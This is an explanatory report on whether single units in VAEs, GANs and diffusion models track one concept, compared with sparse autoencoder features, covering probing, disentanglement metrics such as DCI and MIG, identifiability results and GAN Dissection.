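# Single-concept units in generative models compared with sparse autoencoder features

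## What it means for one unit to track one concept

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a set of data to produce new examples like it. Image generators are the most familiar kind. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress a picture into a short list of numbers and rebuild the picture from that list. The part that rebuilds pictures can then turn random numbers into a new picture. A generative adversarial network (GAN) also turns random numbers into pictures, but it learns against a second network that scores how real its output looks. A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and it produces a picture by starting from pure static and removing the noise over many steps.

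These networks all compute in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and outputs another, and the numbers that a given input produces are the network's activations. A unit is one number in such a list. Some units seem to track a single concept that a person could name, such as a smile, a tree or baseball, although nobody designed them to. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on another network's activations to produce units like these. Measuring how SAE units compare with the ones nobody designed requires first defining what it means for a unit to track a single concept.

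### Two things called "latent space"

"Latent space" refers to two different spaces in a generative model, which are easily confused. One is the space of codes, the lists of numbers from which the model produces samples. Each coordinate of a code is a latent variable. The other is the space of hidden activations, which are everything the network computes between the code and the picture. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) lists interpretable directions in the latent spaces of GANs and interpretable neurons inside GANs as separate evidence for readable structure in networks.

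The difference affects what an experimenter can do. A latent variable is an input, so anyone can set it by hand and look at the picture. A hidden unit depends on the code and on every layer before it. To change it one has to break into the computation, and the result may be a state that no code would ever have produced. In a diffusion model the code is the initial noise, as large as the sample itself, and a single pixel of static is an unlikely place to look for a concept; the candidates there are hidden units. (There is a further use to watch for: Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, call the SAE's own list of outputs "the latent". "SAE feature" is a safer name for an entry in that list.)

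### Why a neuron need not mean anything

A monosemantic unit responds to only one concept, while a polysemantic unit responds to several. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes two polysemantic neurons. One, in a vision model, responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The other, in a small language model, responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Monosemantic neurons appear to be rare in language models. According to the essay *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 produced a short explanation that accounted for more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2.

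Whether one unit tracks one concept depends partly on geometry. A layer's activations form a vector, a point in a space with one axis per unit. Elhage and colleagues think of concepts as directions in this space, and a direction need not lie along an axis. If we multiply all the vectors in which a language model stores its words by an invertible matrix $M$, and build $M^{-1}$ into the weights that read them, the model behaves exactly as before, though each coordinate now holds a different quantity. We therefore have no special reason to expect a single coordinate of these vectors to match a concept. The same is true of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer (the standard design for language models) reads from and adds to. Neurons are different because the network applies a nonlinearity to each of them separately, such as a ReLU, which replaces negative values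 with zero. Rotating the vector before this step would change the result. Elhage and colleagues call axes that the architecture singles out in this way a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to align with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

Superposition pulls the other way. This is the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, as overlapping directions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with $n$. Let concept $i$ have a direction $W_i$ of length one and be present with strength $x_i$, so that the activation vector is $\sum_i x_i W_i$. Reading off concept $j$ along its own direction then gives

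$$x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} x_i \,(W_i \cdot W_j).$$

The sum is interference from the other concepts. If each concept is rare, most terms in the sum are zero on any given input, so the network can store extra concepts with little interference.

Elhage and colleagues observed this in tiny networks with five concepts and two dimensions. When the concepts were always present, the network stored only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so one concept at full strength produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction, which is small enough for a negative bias and a ReLU to filter out. A neuron along one axis of that plane would pick up two other concepts at about a third of their strength, even if the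 axis pointed straight at one concept.

Removing superposition would not be enough to make each neuron track one concept. Bricken and colleagues give the example of one on/off neuron and four mutually exclusive, equally common concepts, each of which calls for a different next word. If the neuron fires only for the first concept, the model has to guess among the other three when the neuron is off, and its average loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two of them, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training for next-word prediction therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

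### Sparse autoencoders

An SAE is an attempt to find the concept directions after the fact. Researchers freeze the network they want to study, the host model, and record its activations on a large body of data. They then train the SAE to rebuild each activation vector $x$ from a few entries of a long learned dictionary. The encoder computes how active each entry is:

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big)_i$$

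The decoder adds up the active entries, each with its own direction $d_i$ in the host's activation space:

$$\hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $W_e$ is a learned matrix and $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets. An SAE feature is one entry of the dictionary, and it has both parts: the activation value $f_i$ and the decoder direction $d_i$. The number of features $m$ is normally much larger than the length of $x$. For a layer of 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 features. The basic loss, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, write it, has two terms:

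$$L(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \lVert f(x) \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises a bad copy. The second adds up the feature activations and so penalises using many features at once.

The second term in the loss, the sparsity penalty, is needed because with more directions than dimensions, there are infinitely many ways to write the same $x$ as a sum, and most would be no easier to interpret than the neurons. The penalty favors sums that use few directions. This assumes that the host model built $x$ from a few concepts out of a very large stock, so that a sparse sum will recover those concepts. Raising $\alpha$ reduces the number of active features but makes the reconstruction less accurate. However, the loss does not measure whether features are meaningful, and SAE features have well-documented defects.

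### The four tests

Concept isolation is the degree to which one unit tracks one concept and nothing else. A unit can fall short of it in more than one way, so it takes four tests:

- Detection: does the unit alone predict the concept?
- Exclusivity: does the unit respond to nothing else?
- Completeness: does that unit hold the concept, or do many units share it?
- Control: does changing the unit change the concept, and only the concept?

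In *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, Zhang and Wang (2026) set a similar ideal for SAEs, in which each unit tracks one concept and each concept has one unit. This roughly matches the middle two tests, although they use "completeness" for whether the dictionary as a whole covers every concept. VAE researchers use disentanglement scores for much the same purpose.

The usual tool for detection is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a labelled concept from activations. A dense probe uses all the units, while a 1-D probe uses only one. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1-D probes on 113 yes-or-no tasks to score, among other things, the units of a diffusion model trained on the activations of Llama, Meta's language model. For each task, they used training data to shortlist candidate units, fitted a logistic regression to each candidate,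 kept the one that did best on validation data, and reported its score on separate test data. Separate test data matter because the best of several hundred candidates will owe some of its validation score to luck.

That score is the AUC, short for area under the (receiver operating characteristic) curve. It equals the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, with ties counting half:

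$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s^+ = s^-)$$

AUC depends only on how a unit's values rank the examples, with 1.0 for perfect separation and 0.5 for chance. A logistic regression on one number either keeps that ranking or reverses it, so the AUC of a 1-D probe equals the AUC of the raw unit or of the unit with its sign flipped.

One of the units that Luo and colleagues found reached an AUC of 0.99 on a task about athletes who play baseball, and the texts that activated it most were also about baseball. Suppose a less selective unit had the value 5 on any text about baseball or chess and 0 on everything else. Its AUC for detecting baseball would be 1.0 if the negatives were all about football, because every positive would score above every negative, and 0.5 if they were all about chess, because every pair would tie. If a share $c$ of the negatives is about chess and the rest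 about football, the AUC is $1 - c/2$. With chess in 1% of the negatives, the AUC is 0.995, which most people would take to mean a near-perfect baseball detector. The unit passes detection but fails exclusivity, and the probe reveals the failure only if someone thought to include enough chess among the negatives.

A neuron can separate a concept from a narrow set of negatives and still respond to many other things. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, looked for neurons that respond to compound words such as "social security". Their negatives were other word pairs that shared one of the two words. Many single neurons separated the classes almost perfectly, but on a much wider body of text the same neurons fired for a huge variety of unrelated phrases. The choice of negatives also determines which concept a probe detects. A probe for politicians trained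 only on names could be detecting anything political, while one trained on politicians' names against random words could be detecting people in general.

A common alternative is to look at the inputs that activate a unit most, but it has the same weakness. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, did this for coordinates of the final layer of BERT, an early language model. Coordinate 221 seemed to stand for song titles on questions from Quora, dated historical events on Wikipedia passages, and something else on novels. Across four datasets, the average coordinate showed 2.5 distinct patterns. Annotators also agreed on seeing a pattern about as often for randomly picked directions (82% of the sets of top sentences) as for these coordinates (80%).

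A better check on exclusivity is to look at everything that activates the unit. Bricken and colleagues did this for an SAE feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads) but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. AUC alone would not have shown how exclusive the feature is, because AUC ignores how rare a concept is. A unit that activated on every Arabic token and 1% of all others would have an AUC of at least 0.99, but only about one in nine of the tokens that activated it would be Arabic.

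No one can prove conclusively that a unit responds to only one concept. Gurnee and colleagues point out that, for a neuron that seems dedicated to French, one would have to define French and then rule out every rare thing the neuron might also respond to. Whether a unit tracks one concept also depends on how finely one divides concepts. *Baseball* can be one concept or several (players, rules, stadiums), so Zhang and Wang define monosemanticity only for a set of concepts at a stated level of detail.

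A first test of completeness is to compare the 1-D probe with the dense probe. A large gap means that other units carry information about the concept that the best single unit lacks. For instance, the Arabic feature does not fire on the prefix "al-", but a second Arabic feature does. A gap can also arise without superposition. Gurnee and colleagues use the example of a "living female soccer player", where three clean neurons, for being alive, being female and playing soccer, would give a poor 1-D probe but an excellent probe on three units. Even when there is no gap, other units may have copies of the concept.

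Testing whether a unit controls a concept requires an intervention, such as ablating the unit (fixing it at zero) or steering with it (pushing its value up or down while the model runs). When Gurnee and colleagues ablated a French neuron in a language model with 70 million parameters, the model's loss rose by 8% on French text and barely rose on text in other languages. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, ablating a French neuron raised the loss on French text by just 0.2%. The effect is highly selective, but most of the processing of French in the larger model evidently happens outside that neuron, so the neuron does badly on completeness.

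Passing the first tests does not predict passing the last. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and trained several types of SAE on the activations of two small language models. Most features were informative about only one of the four concepts. But each concept was spread over many features, and a probe generally kept improving until it used about ten of them. The researchers then steered with the best feature for each concept value and divided the shift in the target by the summed shifts in all the values of the other concepts. A perfectly selective feature would have a very large ratio. The average ratio ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across the SAEs, so the other concepts together usually shifted more than the target did, though a few individual features did much better. The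 sum grows with the number of concepts tested, so the exact figures are hard to compare with those from other studies. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the features that respond to a concept in the input are largely different from those that drive it in the output. If so, even a feature that detects only one concept may be the wrong one to steer with.

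## Latent variables in variational autoencoders

The latent variables of a VAE are unusually easy to test because there are often only about ten of them, and researchers can train the VAE on artificial pictures for which they know every cause of variation. Work on these variables began several years before anyone trained SAEs on language models, and much of it started from a small change to VAE training.

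### The VAE objective and what β changes

A VAE has an encoder and a decoder. For each picture $x$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_j$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for every latent variable $z_j$ ("latent" for short). The VAE draws each latent at random from the normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from the draws. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the data:

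$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction of the input. In the second, $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ is the prior, which normally treats the latents as independent standard normal variables. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far $q(z|x)$ is from $p(z)$. An ordinary VAE has $\beta = 1$, while the β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2017, has $\beta > 1$.

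For normal distributions the penalty works out to

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \left(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_j^2\right).$$

A latent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on every picture adds no KL penalty, but it carries no information. A latent with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1 on a given picture adds a penalty of about 2.3, which becomes 9.2 when multiplied by $\beta = 4$. Raising β therefore increases the penalty for encoding information in the latents.

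The penalty also affects how the latents relate to one another. Averaged over the data, it splits into three parts, which Estermann, Marks and Yanik (2020), in *Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time*, set out:

$$I(x;z) \;+\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\Big(q(z)\,\Big\|\,\prod_j q(z_j)\Big) \;+\; \sum_j D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_j)\,\|\,p(z_j)\big)$$

Here $q(z)$ is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. The first part is the information the code carries about the picture. The second, the total correlation, is zero only if the latents are statistically independent. The third measures how far each latent's own distribution is from the prior. Raising β puts more weight on all three, while two later variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, put the extra weight only on the total correlation.

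Researchers expected this pressure to give one factor per latent because the factors behind their test pictures were independent. For example, knowing an object's shape did not help predict its position. If the latents are also independent and together describe the picture, it seems natural for each to represent one factor.

### Pictures with known factors

Most of the testing has used two sets of artificial images, dSprites and Shapes3D. dSprites has 737,280 images of a white shape on a black background, and five factors determine each image: shape (square, ellipse or heart), size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. Shapes3D has 480,000 images of an object in a room. Its six factors are floor hue, wall hue, object hue, object size, object shape and viewing angle.

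These datasets come with a complete list of factors, which removes a difficulty that exclusivity tests face in language models, where nobody can list everything a unit might respond to. However, good results on coloured blocks may not carry over to photographs.

A latent traversal is a simple test of control. The researcher encodes a picture, changes one latent in steps while holding the rest fixed, and decodes each step. *DAVA* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2023) shows a traversal for a VAE trained on photographs of celebrities, in which one latent changes the person's fringe and little else that is visible. But the result of a traversal depends on the starting picture and the viewer's judgment, so researchers also use numerical scores.

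### Scoring latents against factors

The DCI scores take their name from disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. To compute them, researchers train a classifier to predict each factor from all the latents and record how much each latent contributes. Let $R_{ij}$ be the importance of latent $j$ for factor $i$, with $K$ factors and $d$ latents. Dividing each column of $R$ by its sum gives $P_{ij}$, and dividing each row by its sum gives $Q_{ij}$. Then

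$$\text{disentanglement} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \rho_j\Big(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}\Big), \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{d} Q_{ij}\log_d Q_{ij}\Big)$$

where $\rho_j$ is latent $j$'s share of the total importance. Each bracket is one minus an entropy, so it equals 1 when all the importance sits in one place and 0 when it is evenly spread. Informativeness is simply how well the classifier predicts the factors.

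The mutual information gap (MIG) uses the information $I(z_j; f_i)$ that each latent alone gives about factor $f_i$. For each factor, it takes the difference between the best and the second-best latent and divides by the factor's entropy $H(f_i)$:

$$\text{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(f_i)}\Big(I(z_{j_i}; f_i) - \max_{j \neq j_i} I(z_j; f_i)\Big)$$

where $j_i$ is the best latent for factor $i$.

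Suppose a dataset has four equally common hues, two sizes and two shapes. Latent 1 separates red and orange from blue and green, and latent 2 separates red and blue from orange and green, so each provides half the information needed to identify the hue. Latent 3 takes four values, one for each combination of size and shape. The table gives the share of each factor's entropy that each latent accounts for, and we can also use these shares as importances.

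| Factor | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Size | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shape | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Latents 1 and 2 each encode one factor, so they score 1 for disentanglement. Latent 3 encodes two factors equally and scores $1 - \log_3 2 \approx 0.37$. Weighting the latents by importance gives an overall disentanglement score of $\tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{1}{6} + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.37) \approx 0.58$. Hue scores 0.37 for completeness and the other two factors score 1, for an average of 0.79. The MIG is $(0 + 1 + 1)/3 \approx 0.67$.

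DCI disentanglement measures exclusivity, and it drops because latent 3 mixes size with shape. DCI completeness and MIG both measure completeness. Their scores are perfect for size and shape and drop only for hue, which is divided between latents. Estermann and Wattenhofer note that MIG penalises a model for storing colour as separate red, green and blue values, or an angle as its sine and cosine, but DCI disentanglement doesn't.

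This affects how models rank. *From Core to Detail* (2026) compares VAEs with normalising flows, which are generative models that map pictures to codes and back without loss. On Shapes3D, every flow had a lower MIG than three of the VAEs, because the flows spread each hue evenly over a pair of coordinates. But one flow had the highest DCI disentanglement, at 0.52, against 0.42 for β-TCVAE. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) reports a VAE variant that had the best DCI score on Shapes3D (0.867) but a MIG of only 0.089. In the same paper, β-VAE had the best DCI disentanglement on dSprites, but its score was only 0.305, so it was far from having one factor per latent.

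### Why independence does not pick out the factors

Suppose a decoder draws pictures from two latents, $z_1$ for size and $z_2$ for hue, both independent and standard normal. Rotate the code by 45 degrees:

$$z_1' = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad z_2' = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new latents also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Var}(z_1) - \mathrm{Var}(z_2)) = 0$, and since they are jointly normal, they are independent. A decoder that rotates the code back and then applies the old decoder will produce exactly the same distribution of pictures. But changing $z_1'$ alone changes both size and hue. The two models fit any collection of pictures equally well, and both have a total correlation of zero.

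In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) proved that the problem is general. For two or more independent latents with any density, infinitely many invertible maps leave the distribution of the code unchanged but make every new latent depend on every old one. One can construct such a map by converting each latent to a normal variable, rotating them together, and converting back. A method trained only on images is therefore not guaranteed to recover the factors unless its assumptions about the model and the data suit those factors.

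The theorem does not prevent a particular training method from preferring some axes over others, and the VAE does prefer some. *Disentanglement Analysis in Deep Latent Variable Models Matching Aggregate Posterior Distributions* (Saha, Joshi and Whitaker, 2025) attributes this to the encoder, which adds noise to each latent separately. If the noise has variance $\sigma_1^2$ on size and $\sigma_2^2$ on hue, rotating the latents by 45 degrees gives their noise a covariance of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2)$. The encoder cannot produce correlated noise, so it can produce the rotated solution only if the two variances are equal. The code thus has a privileged basis, although the prior is rotationally symmetric. However, the amount of noise a latent can have without spoiling the reconstruction depends on how much the latent changes the pixels, and pixel changes need not match human concepts.

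Saha and colleagues also tested models without this preference. They held one factor fixed, varied the others, and looked for the direction in which the codes varied least. On Shapes3D, one such model had a MIG of 0.08 along its own axes but 0.67 along the directions they found. The figures for β-TCVAE were 0.40 and 0.46. So a model can have a clean direction for nearly every factor and hardly any latent that tracks one. (The method uses the known factors to find the directions, so it is a way to evaluate a model and not a way to train one.)

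Some evidence suggests that the axes β-VAE tends to learn also occur in brains. In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins and colleagues (2021) compared the latents of β-VAEs trained on faces with single neurons in macaque face patches, areas of the visual cortex that respond strongly to faces. Individual neurons matched individual latents more closely than they matched the units of several alternative models, including deep classifiers and a handcrafted model of faces. The researchers could also reconstruct new faces by feeding signals from a handful of neurons into the β-VAE's decoder. This suggests that the two systems divide up faces in a similar way. But real faces have no agreed list of factors, so the match cannot establish that either the latents or the neurons are exclusive to one concept.

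### How much depends on luck

Locatello and colleagues followed their proof with an experiment on 14,400 models. They trained six kinds of VAE, including β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on each of eight datasets, at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds per setting. All the models had ten latents and the same network design. They scored the models with seven measures of disentanglement.

No kind of VAE was consistently better than the rest, and the kind used explained only 37% of the variance in the scores on average. Kind and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the other 41%. Because the seed had such a large effect, runs with poor settings often scored higher than runs with good ones.

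Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, were little help in recognising the lucky runs. Good settings also did not carry over well to other datasets and measures. Settings chosen with labels did at least as well as a random choice in 81.9% of trials on the same dataset and measure, in 59.6% when only the dataset changed, and in 52.7% when both changed.

The penalties made the sampled codes less correlated. But researchers usually score the encoder's means, without the noise, as the units, and for β-VAE and β-TCVAE a stronger penalty substantially increased the total correlation of the means. Some of the independence that training achieved therefore held only for the noisy samples.

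Most of the measures ranked models very similarly on dSprites and two of its variants, but only somewhat similarly on other datasets. MIG and DCI disentanglement were among the pairs with the most similar rankings, which suggests that exclusivity and completeness often occur together in VAEs, even though neither implies the other. The two scores can still differ sharply for an individual model. Of two models with similar-looking traversals on Shapes3D, one had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score of 0.77, and the other had 0.33 and 0.94. I would not put much weight on a small difference in either score, particularly from a single seed.

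### What can break the tie

The most direct remedy is to use a few labels. Estermann and colleagues trained groups of VAEs on dSprites and repeatedly replaced the weaker ones with copies of the stronger, ranking them by mutual information gap (MIG) on 1,000 labelled images out of the dataset's 737,280. This gave higher scores and less variation between runs than using the same number of labels to pick the best VAE after training.

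They also tried to do without labels by favouring settings under which models with different seeds learned similar latents. The latents then matched across models but captured only the factors that change the most pixels. One example scored 0.899 for agreement, 0.198 for MIG and 0.210 for DCI disentanglement. Agreement between runs is therefore weak evidence that the latents cover all the factors. In *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026) also match latents across runs, and they propose a way to measure how well separated the latents are without knowing the factors.

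An auxiliary variable, such as the time at which a camera took each picture, can also help identify the original latents. Suppose size varies more than hue in the morning and less in the afternoon. The rotated latents $z_1'$ and $z_2'$ then have a nonzero covariance of $\tfrac{1}{2}(\mathrm{Var}(z_1) - \mathrm{Var}(z_2))$ within each period. Requiring the latents to be uncorrelated in both periods therefore rules out every rotation except those that only reorder the axes or flip their signs. Proofs for arbitrary nonlinear maps need further conditions.

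Sparsity can also distinguish the original code from the rotated one. In *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity*, Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues (2023) consider a learner with many labelled prediction tasks, each of which depends on only a few factors. If a task depends on size alone, a linear predictor needs one latent with the original code but two with the rotated code, because $z_1 = (z_1' + z_2')/\sqrt{2}$. A predictor that may use only as many latents as there are relevant factors will therefore fit the task worse with the rotated code.

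Their theorem makes this precise. Let $f(x)$ be the vector of true factors and $\hat{f}(x)$ the learned code. Under the theorem's conditions, the best code satisfies

$$\hat{f}(x) = D P f(x),$$

where $P$ reorders the factors and $D$ rescales each one. The learner must have infinitely many tasks, the encoder must be continuous, and each task's labels must depend on the factors through a linear map. Each predictor may use no more latents than the true one does. The tasks must also be varied enough. Among tasks that use the same factors, for example, the weights must not all lie on one line or take only a finite number of values. The factors themselves may be correlated, which the usual VAE penalties do not allow for.

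This result does not cover SAEs, which have no labelled tasks and are sparse in the number of features active on each input. SAEs have another advantage because their decoder is linear, whereas the impossibility theorem relies on nonlinear maps. Locatello and colleagues point to a classical result that independent sources can be recovered from a linear mixture if they are not normally distributed, and concepts that are usually absent are far from normal. Applying this result to SAEs requires assuming that the host model adds up its concepts linearly. An SAE is also used to find more concepts than there are dimensions, so the classical guarantee does not transfer directly.

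### Diffusion models with an encoder

A VAE's reconstructions tend to be blurry, so recent work replaces its decoder with a diffusion model. In a diffusion autoencoder, an encoder turns the image into a short code, which guides a diffusion model as it removes noise. This gives the diffusion model a small set of latents in addition to its initial noise.

Even with the better decoder, disentanglement still depends on the random seed. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Training Trajectories in Diffusion Representation Learning*, trained a small diffusion autoencoder on Shapes3D with 25 seeds. All the runs ended with similar reconstructions, but their disentanglement differed widely. Some runs learned to copy images before they made much progress on separating the factors, and they ended with lower disentanglement than runs that improved more gradually on both. The researchers suspected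 that skip connections were the cause, because they carry fine detail past the middle of the denoising network and so let it rely less on the code.

They therefore added gates that keep these connections almost shut at first, controlled which noise levels the model trained on early, and changed how the loss weights the different noise levels. Over ten seeds on Shapes3D, DCI disentanglement rose from 0.828 ± 0.099 to 0.926 ± 0.043. The new loss weighting alone gave 0.932 ± 0.077, so the gates and the noise schedule mainly reduced the spread between seeds. On Cars3D, a set of car images, the score rose from 0.208 to 0.527, but on a third dataset it fell slightly, from 0.627 to 0.602.

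The final model's MIG on Shapes3D was only 0.353, although its DCI disentanglement was above 0.9. This probably means that most latents encode a single factor but many factors are spread across several latents, so the units do much better on exclusivity than on completeness.

### VAEs and sparse autoencoders on the same factors

*Disentanglement Beyond Static vs. Dynamic* (Barami, Berman and colleagues, 2025) scored a sparse autoencoder, a VAE and a β-VAE on the same known factors, using video versions of Shapes3D and dSprites. The summary score averages up to ten measures, including tests that swap parts of the code between two videos and check what changes.

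| Dataset | Sparse autoencoder | VAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| dSprites, static version | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| dSprites, dynamic version | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Each model ranked first once, so none was best overall. The comparison also does not quite match this report's question, because the sparse autoencoder was trained on the videos themselves rather than on a host model's activations. In addition, the DCI scores apply to groups of latents, so they do not show whether any single unit isolates a factor.

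*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?* (2024) describes an experiment that comes closer to how researchers use SAEs on language models. The SAEs were trained on the code of another autoencoder, using simulated data whose underlying variables were known. In SAEs that keep only the $k$ largest activations (Top-K SAEs), the number of features per variable grew roughly exponentially with the width of the SAE, regardless of $k$. This counts against completeness, since wider SAEs split each variable among more features.

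VAEs can also be sparse, but *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) points out that a VAE latent that is inactive for some inputs tends to be inactive for all of them. The VAE therefore represents every input with the same small set of latents, whereas a different small set of SAE features is active for each input. A fixed set suits dSprites, where every image has a size and a position, but it suits text less well because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

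Combining the two methods has not worked well so far. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds the VAE's KL penalty to a Top-K SAE. With the variance fixed, the KL term only penalized squared activations. Random sampling made reconstruction collapse because the noise changed which features were among the $k$ largest. The noise that gives a VAE its preferred axes therefore cannot be added to a Top-K SAE without other changes.

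## Object units and style channels in image GANs

Photographs lack the complete list of factors that dSprites provides, so researchers looking for single-concept units in GANs that produce kitchens, churches or faces needed another source of labels. They mostly used a second trained network to label the contents of each generated picture. This let them test thousands of units on realistic pictures, but only for concepts that the second network could label.

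### Matching channels to objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) studied Progressive GAN, which turns a random vector $z$ into a picture through a stack of convolutional layers. Each layer outputs a set of channels, 512 in the layers discussed here. Each channel applies one learned filter at every location, producing a coarse grid of values over the picture called a feature map. The researchers counted each channel as one unit. Later layers compute the whole picture from these maps, so if the picture shows a tree, the maps must contain the information that a tree is present. It was unclear whether a few units carry that information or it is spread over all of them.

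To find out, they stretched a unit's feature map to the size of the picture and marked every pixel where the value was above a threshold. A segmentation network (the segmenter) marked every pixel that belonged to, say, a tree. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels with both marks divided by the number with at least one:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \wedge s_c(x)\big|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,\big|(r_u^{\uparrow} > t_{u,c}) \vee s_c(x)\big|}$$

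Here $r_u^{\uparrow}$ is the upsampled activation map of unit $u$, $s_c(x)$ is the segmenter's mask for concept $c$ in image $x$, and the bars denote the number of pixels. The threshold $t_{u,c}$ maximizes the ratio of the two masks' mutual information to their joint entropy on a separate set of images.

IoU is a stricter measure of exclusivity than AUC. Suppose trees cover 1% of all pixels, and a unit marks all of them along with 1% of the other pixels. Its AUC is 0.995, but its IoU is about 0.5. IoU also falls when the unit misses tree pixels, so it partly measures completeness.

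One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, although the tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint. A unit in a living-room generator matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29. A unit counted as a match if its IoU was above 0.05 and its pixel accuracy was above 0.75. If a unit and a concept mark equal areas, an IoU of 0.34 means that about half of each area overlaps, and an IoU of 0.05 means that just under a tenth does.

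The matches were concentrated in the middle of the network. In the first layer of the living-room generator, only two units matched anything, and both tended to activate on the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7, out of 14, had many units for objects and their parts, while units from layer 10 onwards matched materials, edges and colours. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar peak at layer 5 of a kitchen generator, with 19 units for whole objects, 41 for parts of objects, one for a material and six for colours. In a scene classifier, by contrast, the last convolutional layer had the most object detectors. The difference makes sense because a generator's last layers have to turn objects into pixels.

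The counts from the two papers are not directly comparable. The kitchen analysis used a fixed threshold, the top 1% of each unit's values, and required an IoU above 0.04. A unit that marks 1% of all pixels can score at most $0.01/0.25 = 0.04$ on a concept that fills a quarter of them, so even a perfect detector of a concept that large would fail.

Better generators also had more units that matched concepts, although no one had trained them to produce such units. When Progressive GAN's discriminator (the network that scores realism) could use statistics from a whole batch of pictures, the generated pictures became more realistic and the number of object, part and material types with a matching unit rose by more than 40%.

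### How far to trust the labels

The segmenter that Bau and colleagues used can label 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Its mean IoU is only 23.4% on objects and 28.8% on parts, so a unit's low score may partly reflect the segmenter's errors. It also mislabels unrealistic images. For an older GAN trained on bedrooms, it produced labels such as "sky" and "ground" until the researchers excluded the units most active on distorted images.

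GAN Dissection also compared its labels with human judgement. For each of the 512 units in layer 4 of the living-room generator, between five and nine people described the marked patches in the pictures that activated the unit most. For 201 units, at least half the descriptions used the same word. The segmenter gave 154 of these units a confident label. The label matched the word people used in 104 cases, and most of the others differed only slightly, such as "ottoman" for "sofa". Raters judged 149 of the 154 labels accurate.

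The failures show the limits of both methods. In one case, people saw sofas in the 20 most activating pictures, but across 1,000 pictures the unit activated mostly on ceilings. As with BERT, looking only at the top examples was misleading. Another unit responded consistently to the white bars at the top and bottom of letterboxed pictures, but the segmenter had no label for them. The test can therefore miss a unit that isolates a concept well.

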